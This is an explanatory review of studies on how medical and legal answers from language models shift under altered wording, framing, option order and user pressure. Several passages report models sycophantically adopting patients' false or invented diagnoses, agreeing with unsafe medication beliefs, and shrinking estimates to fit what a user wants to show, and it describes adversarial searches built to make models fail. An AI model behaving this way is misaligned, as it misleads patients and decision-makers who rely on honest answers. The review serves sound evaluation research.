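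The median failure rate was 94%. Commercial models failed on about 87% of the questions and open models on 98%. The most robust model, o4-mini, failed on 69%. The researchers also tried the method on 192 open-ended conversations from HealthBench, using the six models that had scored best on them. The program picked something that a reply had got right, such as sending the patient to an emergency department, and altered the conversation to try to make the model get it wrong. It succeeded 76% of the time on average.

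The audit measures how often repeated attempts to make a model fail succeed at least once, so the figure rises with the number of attempts. A 94% result for a model that scores 86% on MedQA therefore does not show that the model gives wrong answers to 94% of real patients. If a model fails on any single alteration with probability p, and the attempts are independent, the chance of at least one failure in five attempts is 1 − (1 − p)⁵. A model that failed 21% of single alterations would reach 69%, which is o4-mini's figure, and one that failed 43% would reach 94%. The real attempts were not independent, because the program learned from each reply, so the failure rate for a randomly chosen alteration could be even lower.

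To calculate the expected failure rate in everyday use, a tester multiplies the model's failure rate on each kind of input by how common that kind is, then adds up the results. Suppose that 90% of messages are plain, 9% contain irrelevant detail and 1% contain a misleading claim, and that a model fails on 5%, 10% and 60% of these respectively. Its expected failure rate is 4.5% + 0.9% + 0.6%, or 6%. A search that can add a misleading claim to every message would find that the same model fails in at least 60% of cases, and both figures would be correct.

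Pan and colleagues describe their alterations as plausible pressures of real use, and some are, since patients add irrelevant stories and clinicians mistype doses. But the audit has no information on how often each kind of input occurs, so nobody can convert 94% into a rate for patients. That information may be hard to get. *Clinical Plausibility in Large Language Model Robustness Testing for Medicine* (2026), a review, notes that the data used in robustness tests often differ from routine clinical records in structure and completeness.

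Nearly all the models gave way within one to three rounds, so persistence does not explain all of the failures. Reversing the question, for instance by asking which option is *not* the treatment, had an average failure rate of 60% by itself, which is high for a change that any medical student would handle easily. Part of this may come from the instruction that several options can be correct, since most of the options in a reversed question are correct and a model may have to name them all.

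A worst-case search is useful for some purposes. A developer who wants to repair a model needs examples of failure, however rare. A hospital whose system accepts messages from strangers has to assume that some of them will try to mislead it. And when an error can kill, as a drug dose ten times too high can, it is useful to know that the error can be provoked at all. Xian, Baker and colleagues (2025), in *Robustness tests for biomedical foundation models should tailor to specifications*, suggest that testers write down which kinds of robustness matter for the task before testing for them. Testers would then try mistyped numbers on a dosing tool, and would give little weight to a high failure rate on reversed exam questions.

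### Tone, typing errors and gender

Gourabathina, Gerych and colleagues (2025), in *The Medium is the Message*, tested altered messages that are much closer to what a clinic might receive. They used 61 questions from cancer patients, each with a summary of the patient's record, and 147 health questions posted on Reddit. They left out conditions that mainly affect one sex and rewrote each message in nine ways, for example by making the patient sound unsure or dramatic, adding typing errors, or changing the patient's gender.

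Four models read the messages, and the researchers recorded whether each reply advised the patient to manage the problem at home, come in for a visit, or get further resources such as a test. Advice on managing at home shifted the most. Colourful language changed this advice in 12.9% of cases over the baseline, and uncertain language in 9.8%. Swapping the patient's gender, removing the gender and adding typing errors each changed the advice in 7% to 8%. Advice about visits shifted less, by about 1% to 5%.

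The usual objection to such experiments is that the change may be medically relevant. A patient who sounds frantic might really be more ill, and the clinicians in *Sense and Sensitivity* sometimes changed their verdict when the tone changed. Gourabathina and colleagues also used a small language model, Llama-3-8B, to rewrite the messages for tone and gender, and it could have altered a medical detail. The colourful versions of the cancer messages were about 15% longer than the originals.

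Neither point applies to the extra spaces, because a simple rule inserted them and could not alter the medical content. Advice on managing at home still changed in 6.4% of cases. Although no doctor would treat a patient differently because of a double space, a language model receives the extra spaces as additional tokens.

These shifts were biased towards too little care, as most of the alterations made the models more likely to recommend less care than a patient needed. Colourful language raised the rate of such errors by 5.9 percentage points on the question of whether to manage at home. The extra spaces led to about 7% more errors for female patients than for male ones. Accuracy also fell when the researchers altered some 1,300 exam-style cases that the models had to diagnose through a simulated conversation.

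The models were GPT-4, two versions of Llama 3 and a medical model called Palmyra-Med, all now well out of date. *Sense and Sensitivity* is the better guide to the effect of tone, because it excluded the cases where the clinicians' verdict also changed, but it doesn't show whether stray spaces still affect the strongest models of late 2026.

### Option order and answer format

The order of the options in a multiple-choice question should not affect which one a model chooses. In *When Chain-of-Thought Backfires*, Sadanandan and Behzadan (2026) tested this with MedGemma on 4,183 questions from Indian medical entrance exams. They shuffled the options, shifted them all by one or two places, or swapped only the wrong ones. On average, the model changed its answer 59.1% of the time.

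One question was about branches of an artery, and the model correctly chose option B, the anterior ethmoidal artery. When a shuffle moved this artery to position A, the model followed the position and chose B again, although B was now a different answer. Swapping only the wrong options reduced accuracy less than moving all the options.

MedGemma's flip rate of 59% can't be applied to models that score 95%, because MedGemma did poorly on the questions to begin with. The smaller version got only 47.6% right with the answer options in their original order, and a model that is close to guessing will easily change its answer when the options move. The result does show that medical training alone doesn't prevent these changes. Sadanandan and Behzadan also tested a partial remedy, which was to present each question with the options in four different orders and take the most common answer. This raised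 accuracy from 45.1% to 49.0%. The four answers also disagreed often enough for disagreement to be a useful warning sign for anyone able to run each question four times.

Asking the model to reason step by step lowered its accuracy from 47.6% to 41.9%. The instruction changed whether 1,262 answers were correct, 750 of them from right to wrong. In a case of organophosphate poisoning, the model identified the poison and named the right antidote, atropine, but then kept reasoning and chose a drug that would have harmed the patient. Replies were limited to 256 tokens, which is short for step-by-step reasoning, so some of the loss may have come from replies that were cut off before they reached an answer.

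The same study shortened the evidence in questions that come with the summary of a research paper. MedGemma scored 45.8% with the full summary, 34.5% with none, and either 44.5% or 13.8% with half, depending on which half was left. The possible answers are only "yes", "no" and "maybe", so blind guessing would get about a third right, and missing knowledge can't explain a score as low as 13.8%. More likely, the model defaulted to one answer or replied in a form that the marking program could not read.

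*Single Answer Is Not Enough* (Taveekitworachai, Pongjirapat and colleagues, 2025) tests a range of models on questions from four medical tests in three formats: multiple choice, open questions with one short answer, and open questions to which the model can give a ranked list of answers. Doctors work with such lists when several diagnoses are possible. A list counts as correct if the right answer is anywhere in it, so list scores should be higher than short-answer scores.

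The researchers also trained copies of one small general model, Qwen2.5-7B, each on a single format. Some copies learned by imitating a stronger model's worked answers, and others by trial and error, with a reward for correct answers.

| Model | Multiple choice | Short answer | List |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 58.7% | 49.2% | 68.5% |
| AlphaMed (medical, rewarded on multiple choice) | 40.5% | 9.5% | 19.3% |
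| Qwen copy, imitation on multiple choice | 39.6% | 48.0% | 57.7% |
| Qwen copy, reward on multiple choice | 39.3% | 46.3% | 40.1% |
| Qwen copy, imitation on lists | 10.7% | 1.2% | 48.9% |
| Qwen copy, reward on lists | 18.2% | 21.9% | 61.6% |

Gemini 2.5 Pro lost about ten points when it had to produce a short answer without options, then gained nineteen when it could give a list. Taveekitworachai and colleagues conclude that models can often produce the right answer but do not put it first. Such a list is useful to a doctor who wants a reminder of what else the illness might be, but a test that accepts only one answer would not measure this ability.

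They also conclude that training by reward makes models more robust across formats than training by imitation, but their figures support this only in part. Among the copies trained on lists, the one trained by reward was more robust. Among those trained on multiple choice, the one trained by imitation did at least as well on all three formats, though its lists averaged 142 items, many of them repeats, and a list that long has more chances to include the right answer. AlphaMed started from the same Qwen model and was also trained by reward on multiple-choice questions, yet its performance fell sharply on short answers, while that of the researchers' own copy did not. The training format seems to matter at least as much as the method, and so do details of the training that nobody has yet isolated.

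### Which models held up

Reasoning models were the steadiest when only the form of a question changed. Their scores fell less than other models' when "None of the other answers" replaced the right option, and held steady when Pan and colleagues told them that several options might be correct. In the search that followed, o4-mini and DeepSeek-R1 most often lasted beyond the third round.

This advantage mostly disappears when the difficulty lies in the case itself. DeepSeek-R1 has the same base model as DeepSeek-V3, with added training in reasoning, but its score on mARC-QA was only two points higher (52% against 50%). In *MedEinst* it kept the old diagnosis in 46% of the cases it had first got right, which is about average. On the HealthBench conversations, o3 scored highest before the alterations but was no more robust to them than the other models. A plausible reason is that writing out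 steps helps a model keep track of the question but does not lead it to identify the one finding that outweighs the rest.

Several medical models did worse than general models in these experiments, but most of them are small, and the general models that beat them are far larger. Several scored close to zero on mARC-QA because their replies strayed from the question. In *MedEinst*, the medical model Baichuan-M2 kept the old diagnosis more often than any other model, at 66%. Nananukul and Kejriwal found that the scores of the two medical models they tested fell the most when the answer options were removed. Comparing models of the same size is fairer, and in the tests by Taveekitworachai and colleagues, the small version of MedGemma beat the general Gemma model of equal size by six to seven points in all three formats.

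## Experiments that change only how a question is framed

Two clients with identical facts should get the same assessment from a lawyer, whether they ask "Do I have a strong case?" or "Is my case hopeless?" Framing experiments test whether a model's answers stay consistent when only the wording changes in this way. The method works in any profession, so several of the studies cover medicine, law and finance together.

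### Slanted questions about the same case

FramingQA, the benchmark by Kim, Bean and colleagues, contains 594 written cases: 294 legal, 200 financial and 100 medical. In 200 of the legal cases, the model decides whether someone's story raises a consumer, courts, employment or torts issue. In the other 94, it identifies hearsay. The financial cases are online forum posts that the model sorts into categories such as debt or fraud. The medical cases are published case reports with several plausible diagnoses. Practitioners in each field chose the correct answers.

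The researchers then wrote slanted questions about each case. The slant can enter in three places:

- The question itself suggests an answer, as in "Is this a courts question?"
- A reason follows the suggestion, as in "Is this a courts question, based on ...?"
- The reason comes first, as background: "Given ..., is this a courts question?"

Each question names either the correct option or a wrong one. Each also has a negated form, such as "This is not a courts question, correct?", which reverses the right answer. A model that always agreed would therefore get exactly half of the questions right.

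In one legal case, someone wants to bring a small claim against a national chain whose local branch has closed, and asks whom to name as the defendant. The correct category is "courts", and "consumer" is one of the wrong ones. The example shows a model answering "yes" to all four of the simplest questions:

| Question | Correct answer | Model's answer |
|---|---|---|
| Is this a courts question? | Yes | Yes |
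| This is not a courts question, correct? | No | Yes |
| Is this a consumer question? | No | Yes |
| This is not a consumer question, correct? | Yes | Yes |

The answer key is debatable, because the benchmark's definition of "consumer" includes small claims about the quality of a service, and this person seems to be an unhappy customer. But the model's answers are both that this is a consumer question and that it isn't, so one of them is wrong regardless of the key.

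Some of the longer versions are harder to defend. In one, the model has to say whether this is a courts question "based on" the user's dissatisfaction with the closed store. The answer key has "no", because the conclusion is right but the reason is wrong, though a sensible person could easily answer "yes".

### What a strict score of zero means

Nine open models answered between 52% and 61% of the yes-or-no questions correctly, but their strict accuracy was zero because none of them answered every version of even one case correctly. The zeros are less surprising given that the averages were close to the 50% a model would get by always agreeing, and that each case has at least 54 yes-or-no versions. Even a model that answered 95% of the questions correctly, with independent errors, would get only about 6% of cases entirely right.

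Kim, Bean and colleagues allow for this by multiplying a model's accuracy on each version, which gives the strict score expected if its errors were independent. The actual scores were nearly always higher. On multiple-choice questions slanted towards a wrong option, for example, the largest Llama model's expected score was 1.5% of cases right on every version, but it got 51.5%. Its errors were concentrated in certain cases, and it answered many others correctly however the question was slanted.

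The negated questions are probably a large part of why the score was zero. In everyday English, "no" in reply to "This is not a consumer question, correct?" can mean "no, it isn't", which the benchmark would mark as wrong. The multiple-choice questions have no negated forms, and the models still got only between 1.4% and 35.2% of those cases right in every version.

The multiple-choice questions are also better evidence of a framing effect, because they include a neutral question for comparison. The models scored 55–62% on the neutral question, 70–90% when the slant favoured the correct option and 48–62% when it favoured a wrong one. Model size made a large difference. When only the question was slanted, the Llama model with 8 billion parameters (the internal numbers that training adjusts) scored 84% if the question named the correct option and 34% if it named a wrong one. The 70-billion-parameter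 version scored 67% and 61%, a gap of six points instead of 50.

The study can't show how the strongest models of late 2026 would perform, because it includes no closed models and none larger than 70 billion parameters. The models had to answer in a few tokens, which left no room for reasoning. The tasks are also simplified. The hearsay questions leave out the exceptions that lawyers argue about, and sorting a forum post into "housing finance" is much simpler than advising someone on a mortgage.

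### Values, time horizons and vivid detail

*Framing Matters* (Hwang, Kim and colleagues, 2026) introduced FRAGILE, a benchmark that tests decisions instead of categories. Each of its 24,070 scenarios offers two options. In some, the model must choose which patient to treat first, which side should win a US Supreme Court case, or which of two obligations to put first, and others are moral dilemmas.

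The researchers first record which option the model prefers. They then use other models to rewrite the scenario in favour of the option the first model rejected, in one of three ways. A value-laden version emphasises a value such as security or care for others. A time-horizon version describes the rejected option by its short-term effects and the preferred one by its long-term effects. A vivid version describes the rejected option as immediate action, so that "censor the post" becomes "hit censor, stopping it from spreading".

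Hwang and colleagues also measured a paraphrase baseline, which the table gives in brackets after the flip rate for each framing.

| Framing | Llama 3.1 8B | Mistral 7B | Qwen2.5 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Value-laden | 39.9% (18.0%) | 36.3% (21.4%) | 47.2% (21.5%) |
| Time horizon | 30.2% (23.3%) | 23.0% (15.9%) | 37.9% (19.8%) |
| Vivid | 17.4% (18.5%) | 8.6% (11.3%) | 14.0% (14.0%) |

Changing the framing led the three models to change 27.6% of their decisions on average. The paper gives the average as 28.6%, but that is the figure for Llama alone. Both figures are misleading without the baseline, because the models change about a fifth of their decisions when the text is simply reworded. Vivid wording had no more effect than simple rewording. Value-laden wording changed roughly twice as many decisions as simple rewording, including in the Supreme Court cases, where it changed 40% to 49%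 of decisions against a baseline of 19% to 25%.

*FRAGILE*, a conference abstract of the same work, reports that the flips consistently follow the framing's intended direction. This is weak evidence that the framing caused them, because there are only two options and the framing always favours the rejected one, so nearly any flip goes in the intended direction.

The value-laden versions also probably change more than the presentation. In one scenario, killing a child would prevent a disaster that might end civilisation. The rewritten version adds that the weight of the threat is "now undeniable" and leaves out the harm to the child's family. The model that checked the rewrites gave this one full marks. Some of the effect may therefore be ordinary persuasion. Litigants do present facts this way, so the result still matters for anyone who wants a model to assess a dispute from one side's account.

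The time-horizon framing had by far its largest effect in medical triage, where it flipped 79% of Llama's decisions, 56% of Mistral's and 55% of Qwen's, compared with paraphrase baselines of 42%, 13% and 24%. But triage depends on how soon each patient will come to harm. If one patient's description now includes words like "immediately" and the other's includes "in the long run", a nurse should probably switch too. In a follow-up test with three patients, Hwang and colleagues themselves defined the correct choice as the most urgent case. Their quality checks couldn't catch the problem because the checking model was told to treat shifts in timing as framing, not as changes of fact.

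The triage result shows that these three models were poor at triage, but not that models are irrational about time. After the time-horizon and vivid rewrites, the three chose the correct patient in only 42% to 51% of cases, about as often as they would by guessing between two patients.

In the same study, GPT-4o-mini flipped 30.5% of its decisions under value-laden wording, 18.8% under time-horizon wording and 7.3% under vivid wording, the same ranking as in the smaller models. Llama 3.1 70B reportedly flipped about 86% under all three. That is hard to reconcile with the other results, particularly for vivid wording, and needs replication before anyone concludes that larger models are worse.

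### Attempts to make decisions steadier

Hwang and colleagues tried several ways to reduce the flip rate. Telling the models to evaluate the options objectively raised it to between 51% and 53%, and asking for a rationale first also raised it. The researchers conclude that such prompts amplify sensitivity to framing, but the prompts may instead have disrupted the models. Two unrelated answers to a two-way choice would differ about half the time, and the prompts also shift the models' original answers, according to the paper's appendix.

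An instruction to rely on core values worked better, but only as a system prompt (the standing instructions a model receives before a user's message). It cut the flip rate by 8 percentage points for Llama, 10 for Qwen and 1 for Mistral. The same kind of instruction helped only Qwen when it was placed just before or after the scenario.

The researchers' own method, VALIGN, changes the model's internal calculations as well as its instructions. They ask the model which values it bases decisions on and record the pattern of internal activity as it processes the question. They also record how that activity shifts when the wording becomes more vivid or the time horizon changes. When the model later makes a decision, VALIGN adds the recorded pattern to its internal activity and removes the shift. Flip rates fell from 28.6% to 13.2% for Llama, from 32.3% to 21.1% for Qwen and from 21.9% to 18.2%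 for Mistral.

VALIGN made decisions steadier, but not always more accurate. It raised accuracy on triage by up to 8 points, but on conflicts between obligations it lowered Llama's accuracy under every framing, and Mistral's fell by 19 points, to 42%, under value-laden framing. The method also requires access to a model's internals, so a hospital or law firm that rents a closed model can't use it.

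### Chance of success or risk of failure

A 60% chance of success is the same as a 40% chance of failure, but people often react differently to the two. In *Same Probabilities, Different Advice*, Zhang, Cui and colleagues (2026) tested whether models do too. They wrote 240 scenarios about health, money, careers and legal disputes, each with a decision such as whether to have a treatment or pursue a refund. Seven models, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, answered "yes", "no" or "uncertain" at four probabilities.

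Switching from gain to loss wording changed the answer in 32.4% of comparisons, but only 0.6% were reversals between "yes" and "no". Most often, the models moved from "uncertain" to "no" or from "yes" to "uncertain" when the wording emphasised failure. GPT-4o-mini changed its answer in 63% of comparisons, GPT-5 in 33%, and Claude Sonnet 4.6, Gemini 3 Flash and Qwen3-VL-235B in 21% to 24%.

The researchers compared these changes with repeated runs of the same prompt. In a smaller test with three models, answers differed 7.1% of the time when the prompts were identical and 34.3% of the time when the framing differed. Neutral rewordings would have been a stronger baseline, since any rewording might have changed some answers. But general instability should change answers in both directions, and 92% of the changes in the main test were towards caution, which is good evidence of a real framing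 effect.

How much the effect of framing matters is less clear. The scenarios mostly don't say how much the person values success or fears failure, so there is no correct answer to compare with. "Uncertain" and "no" may both be reasonable replies to someone considering an investment with a 40% chance of paying off. Still, the way a brochure expressed the odds could determine whether a client invests.

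Stating both probabilities in the prompt reduced the rate of changed answers from 34.2% to 6.7%, about the same as when an identical prompt was run again. Telling the model to work out the complementary probability itself reduced the rate only to 22.8%. Stating both probabilities works largely because it makes the two prompts nearly identical, so the improvement doesn't show that the models became more robust. That hardly matters to a company that builds an advice tool, because its software can add the missing probability before sending the question to the model.

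Framing effects also depend on the subject. Payne (2025), in *An Analysis of AI Decision Under Risk*, gave o3, GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4 and other models choices between a safe option and riskier ones with the same expected value. In a business merger, the models chose the safe option 66% of the time under loss wording and 62% under gain wording, a negligible difference. In a decision about changing careers, loss wording made them more cautious. In a sports final, they chose the riskiest tactic 86% of the time under loss wording and 1% under gain wording.

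The two versions of the sports question differed in more than framing, because the team was level in the gain version and 15 points behind in the loss version. With two minutes left, a team that far behind has good reason to gamble. Payne also gave two of the models purely mathematical versions of such choices, and the pattern disappeared. A financial adviser might therefore get more consistent answers by giving a model the numbers without the story, although the story often contains facts that the advice should reflect.

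### Patients who insist

Users can also press for a particular answer after the model has given its own. Manoranjan, Mock and colleagues (2026), in *The Patient Is Always Right?*, tested this with 1,391 medical cases and nine models. Each model read a case and listed its five most likely diagnoses. Another model then played a patient who insisted three times that they had a particular condition, without reporting any new symptoms. The condition was sometimes a close alternative to the correct diagnosis, sometimes an unrelated disease and sometimes one the researchers had invented, such as "Avernex syndrome".

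On average, the models ended with the patient's false belief as their leading diagnosis in 23.2% of conversations, and in 32.1% of those where the belief was a close rival to the correct diagnosis. In the close-rival conversations, the rate was lower for the two closed models, which power the free versions of popular chatbots. It was 10.7% for Claude Sonnet 5 and 15.7% for GPT-5.6 Luna.

The invented diseases are the clearest test of sycophancy because nothing could justify accepting them. Gemma-3-27B accepted them in half of the conversations, GPT-5.6 Luna in 2.8% and Claude Sonnet 5 in none. Medical training reduced the rate to 26.2% in MedGemma-27B, which is built on the same base model as Gemma-3-27B.

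Models that resisted the patient's suggestion did not always keep their original diagnosis. GPT-5.6 Luna changed its leading diagnosis in 41.5% of the conversations about a close rival, usually to a third condition that the patient had never mentioned. A study that counted only the times a model adopted the patient's suggestion would have missed most of these changes. A control patient who expressed mild doubt but suggested nothing caused more changes than most of the patients who named a disease. Models often seem to react to being challenged, whatever the patient believes. Some of the abandoned diagnoses were probably wrong, because many of the cases are very difficult, but the patient had given the models no medical reason to reconsider.

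Patients can also press a model to agree with an unsafe belief. *MedPRESS* (Joy and Farhan, 2026) uses 600 scripted conversations in which a user holds a dangerous belief, for example that it is fine to take two products that both contain acetaminophen. The user first asks about the belief, then cites personal experience, friends and online material in turn, and finally demands agreement. Across 20 model configurations, 5.9% of replies agreed with the belief at the first question, 58.5% after the appeal to personal experience and 75.7% after the final demand.

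These rates are high partly because a reply that supported the belief was marked unsafe even if it included warnings. Most of the models were also small or old. GPT-5.4-Mini did best, but it still gave at least one unsafe reply in half of its conversations. DeepSeek-V4-Flash, also from 2026, agreed with the unsafe belief in 66% of its replies, so newer models aren't necessarily safer. Telling the models not to be sycophantic reduced unsafe agreement from 58% to 44% on average. Turning on reasoning delayed the first unsafe reply by almost two turns for GPT-OSS-20B and by less than half a turn for two other models, but made it come earlier for Phi-4-Mini.

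A user may also attribute a false claim to an expert. *Gated Activation Steering for Reducing Sycophancy & Hallucination in Medical Question Answering* (2026) describes a test with ten health records and five levels of pressure, the highest of which attributes the claim to a clinician mentioned in the record. Larger models resisted much better than small ones, but GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5 still gave in occasionally. Ten records are too few to estimate how often this would happen in practice.

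### Users who say what they hope to find

Allen and Peterson (2026), in *Intelligence Without Integrity*, tested a subtler kind of pressure, in which the user makes no false claim. They gave 14 closed models an invented dataset of hospital prices before and after a merger. They built price rises into three of the six departments, so they knew the true effect was an average increase of about 4.2% by the end of the period. Each model analysed the data many times under three requests. One began "I want to determine whether hospitals raise prices post merger". The other two began "I want to show that", followed by a claim either that prices rose or that they did not.

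The models that were most accurate under the neutral request often changed their estimates the most. When the user wanted to show that prices had not risen, Claude Opus 4.5, GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Pro and Grok-4 all reported much smaller effects than under the neutral request. The overall pattern was similar when the researchers relabelled the hospitals as shops.

One could object that "I want to show" is an instruction, and that a model following it acts as an advocate's assistant would. Allen and Peterson reply that a helpful assistant could present the findings favourably without changing the estimate. This seems right for research and for a company deciding whether to go ahead with a merger. It is less obvious for a lawyer preparing one side's argument, although that lawyer would also want to know the honest estimate before the other side's expert presents it.

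The evidence that more accurate models are less stable is weaker than the evidence that framing shifts the models' estimates. Allen and Peterson measure the shift as a proportion of the neutral estimate, so a drop of one percentage point counts as 50% for a model that had estimated 2%, but only 10% for a model that had wrongly estimated 10%. Models that overestimate the effect will therefore look steadier. The researchers also used a score that rewards good methods and correct findings. The best models lost the most on this score under pressure, but they had started with the highest scores and so had more points to lose.

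All 14 models predate the strongest systems of late 2026. Someone who wants an unbiased estimate can avoid the problem by asking the neutral question, but a manager who receives only the finished analysis can't tell which question the analyst asked.

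## Experiments with legal questions

When experimenters alter a medical question, they can usually ask a clinician for the right answer. This often doesn't work in law, because qualified people disagree even about the original question. US federal appeals courts typically decide cases in panels of three judges, and in a hard case two may sign one well-argued opinion while the third signs another. On such questions, testers have to score consistency (which legal researchers often call stability) separately from correctness, because a model that keeps changing its answer might be giving a defensible one each time. A tiny edit can also be legally relevant. For example, a case can turn on whether a contract notice arrived on time or one day late.

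### Close cases, asked twenty times

Blair-Stanek and Van Durme (2025), in *LLMs Provide Unstable Answers to Legal Questions*, built 500 questions from federal appeals decided two to one. They had o1 change the names and summarise each case in three paragraphs of facts and one paragraph of argument for each side, with the arguments meant to be equally strong. They then asked three models from 2024 each question 20 times, with identical text and a temperature of zero. They counted a model as unstable on a question if its 20 answers did not all name the same winner.

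| Model | Questions on which the winner changed | Answers that agreed with the court |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 10.6% | 52.9% |
| GPT-4o | 43.0% | 53.9% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 50.4% | 46.4% |

Claude was far more consistent than GPT-4o but agreed with the court no more often. The paper rates both as slightly better than chance, with a margin of error of one percentage point. That margin is calculated as if all 10,000 answers from a model were independent, but the 20 answers to each question are mostly the same. The real sample is closer to 500 questions and the margin closer to four points, so all three models did about as well as chance. This result doesn't count heavily against the models, because the judges themselves disagreed and o1 had evened out the arguments.

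Like strict accuracy, the share of unstable questions depends on the number of runs. For many of the questions on which GPT-4o and Gemini were unstable, only a few of the 20 runs gave an answer that differed from the rest, so a test with five runs would have classed many of them as stable.

A legal expert read pairs of opposite answers from the same model and found no unsound analysis in any of them. The answers differed because they gave the arguments different weight. In one case, Colorado had barred lawyers and treatment centres from using criminal records to find clients. The outcome depended on whether the ban went further than necessary to serve the state's interest, and each of the three models gave inconsistent answers to that question.

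*Caveat Lector* (2024) points out that several conflicting answers may be viable when a question allows more than one legal approach. A lawyer looking for arguments might welcome the variety, but it is much harder to defend if the model decides the case. Blair-Stanek and Van Durme compare the models to a Virginia judge whom the state's supreme court removed for settling a custody dispute with a coin toss. Litigants in real courts also depend on luck, because another panel might have ruled the other way. The study doesn't measure how often judges would change their minds on rereading the same file.

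If models changed their answers mainly where the law is unsettled, users could treat a changed answer as a warning. All three models changed their answers on only 24 of the 500 questions, about twice as many as expected by chance, so most of the instability was specific to one model. But all the questions were close, so the study did not test whether models change their answers less often on easy ones.

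In *The Lawyer That Never Thinks*, Alsagheer, Kamal and colleagues (2025) repeated questions that have an agreed answer. They put multiple-choice questions from the US bar exam to six older models, including GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, 12 times each over 30 days. The answers varied substantially, and the researchers concluded that the models exploit statistical patterns instead of reasoning about law. Part of their evidence is a low intraclass correlation, which compares differences between questions with differences between repeated answers. This is weak support, because a model that gets nearly every question right can also have a low value, as its results barely differ between questions. The researchers also used default settings, and the companies may have updated the models during the month.

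### Consistent models that disagree with each other

Running one model repeatedly doesn't show whether another model would consistently give the opposite answer. Vanderbilt Law School's *The AI's Philosophy of Contract* tested five models on whether someone should break a contract when a better offer comes along and the other party can be fully compensated. An economist might say yes, while someone who thinks promises are binding might say no. In the baseline condition, GPT-5 recommended breaking the contract 100% of the time and Claude Opus 4.1 only 3.9% of the time. Both models were highly consistent, but the advice a client received would have depended almost entirely on which one the client used.

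Models can also agree on a question that human experts reasonably dispute. In *A Two-Phase Stability Study of LLM Judges and Bar Council Examiners* (2026), three trained examiners and 26 models graded the same 15 answers from Thailand's bar exam. Everyone agreed where the grading rules were explicit, but where the rules didn't address an issue, one examiner read them differently from the other two, and both readings were coherent. On the disputed items, 22 of the 26 models gave scores in or near the majority's range, and none consistently followed the minority. The sample of answers is very small, but the result is a reason not to treat agreement among models as proof that a legal question is settled.

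Models may do better if they are allowed to say that a question is hard. *How Do LLMs Understand Legal Philosophy?* (2026) compared models with three people who had read a court's opinion and the dissent. Every model chose "hard to say" more often on questions where the three people disagreed. Many legal tests, including most of FramingQA, allow only yes-or-no answers.

### What ordinary readers would understand

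American judges often interpret a disputed term by its "ordinary meaning", or how ordinary speakers would understand it. In 2024 federal appeals judge Kevin Newsom asked ChatGPT for the ordinary meaning of "landscaping" in an insurance dispute over an in-ground trampoline. He reasoned that models learn from such varied text that they can predict how people use words. Researchers can test this claim by asking people what a term means and comparing their answers with a model's.

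In *Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models Are Unreliable Judges*, Choi (2025) had Claude 3.5 paraphrase each of five contract disputes 2,000 times. The probabilities that various models gave to the two possible readings shifted considerably with the wording. Purushothama, Min and colleagues (2025), in *Prompting from the bench*, note that some paraphrases changed the wording substantially, so some of the shifts may be justified.

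Their own study kept the facts and the policy fixed and varied only the question. It used 138 insurance scenarios and nine hand-written forms of question, such as "is John covered by the insurance—yes or no?", the same question ending in "no or yes", and a request to agree or disagree that John is not covered. The researchers tested GPT-4 and 14 open models, many of which had little or no training beyond pretraining. They chose models of this kind because Newsom's argument relies on the volume of pretraining text.

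In 2,061 of the 2,070 combinations of model and scenario, at least one form of the question got a different verdict from the rest. This overstates the models' inconsistency. GPT-4 gave the same verdict to at least seven of the nine forms on 125 of the 138 scenarios. Two-thirds of the differing verdicts came from four forms, three of which involved disagreement or negation, which can confuse people too. A fairer measure leaves out those four forms, and the models still gave the same verdict to all five remaining forms on only a third of the scenarios.

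When asked the plain yes-or-no question, three of the models each gave the same verdict on all 138 scenarios.

About 30 people had judged each scenario in an earlier study. Of the models tested, GPT-4 gave probabilities on the plain question that most closely tracked the share of people who thought the customer was covered, explaining 60% of the variation. Even with a cut-off chosen using the human answers, GPT-4 matched the majority on only 83% of scenarios, while always answering "covered" would have matched it on 61%. Martínez (2025), in *Traditional and Computational Canons*, found similar agreement on a different set of cases but drew a more favourable conclusion, because judges don't always match lay readers either. Purushothama and colleagues think an error in about one case in six is too many for a court. Whether they are right depends partly on the alternative, since a survey of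 readers would be better than GPT-4 but a judge's own intuition might not be.

One of GPT-4's worst misses shows a weakness in the comparison. In the scenario, an artist fills a bathtub with paint, the tub cracks, and the paint damages her house. Her insurance policy covers an "escape of water" from an "internal source". Only 17% of people said she was covered, presumably because paint isn't water, while GPT-4 strongly favoured coverage. But the researchers' prompt told the model to consider only the phrase "internal source", and a bathtub is arguably an internal source.

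Newer models are less sensitive to the form of the question. Petersen, Purushothama and Schneider (2026) tested GPT-5 on similar scenarios, in a paper also called *Sense and Sensitivity* but unrelated to the clinical study. Purushothama and colleagues report that GPT-5 with reasoning was fairly robust to rewording, but its answers still differed from those of human readers. Grimmelmann, Sobel and Stein (2026) argue in *Generative Misinterpretation* that models are not yet fit for use in judges' chambers, both because they are unreliable and because nobody has shown that a model's answer measures ordinary meaning at all. Better consistency addresses only the first objection.

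*Ambiguity Collapse by LLMs* (2026) points out that a judge who asks a model for the ordinary meaning of a term assumes that there is one correct answer. Even if the model always matched the majority, a plain "yes" would not show the judge that readers had split 55 to 45, as a survey would.

### An appeal that judges had already decided

For most altered legal questions, nobody knows how a judge would have responded to the change. *Judge AI* (Posner and Saran, 2026) avoided this problem by reusing an experiment in which 31 US federal judges, and later 91 law students, had decided an appeal closely modelled on a real war crimes case. The defendant had supplied an army that attacked civilians. The main legal issue was whether convicting him of aiding the crimes required proof that he had "specifically directed" his help towards them.

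The experiment varied the precedent and the defendant's character, which was meant to be legally irrelevant. Each participant received a precedent that favoured either upholding or reversing the conviction. The defendant was either a remorseful man who had worked for reconciliation after the war or an unrepentant one who had ridiculed the tribunal. Posner and Saran ran GPT-4o 25 times on each of the four versions. The table shows how often each group upheld the conviction.

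| Precedent favours | Defendant | GPT-4o | Judges | Students |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Upholding | Sympathetic | 100% | 40% | 91% |
| Upholding | Unsympathetic | 96% | 100% | 92% |
| Reversing | Sympathetic | 80% | 83% | 60% |
| Reversing | Unsympathetic | 72% | 88% | 61% |

The judges were much kinder to the sympathetic defendant when the precedent was against him. GPT-4o and the students showed no significant effect of sympathy. Posner and Saran's conclusion that GPT-4o applies precedent correctly is generous, because although it responded to precedent in the right direction, it still upheld the conviction in 76% of runs when the precedent favoured reversal. These decisions weren't strictly errors, since the precedent was persuasive, not binding. Posner and Saran suggest that the model may lean towards upholding convictions because most real appeals fail.

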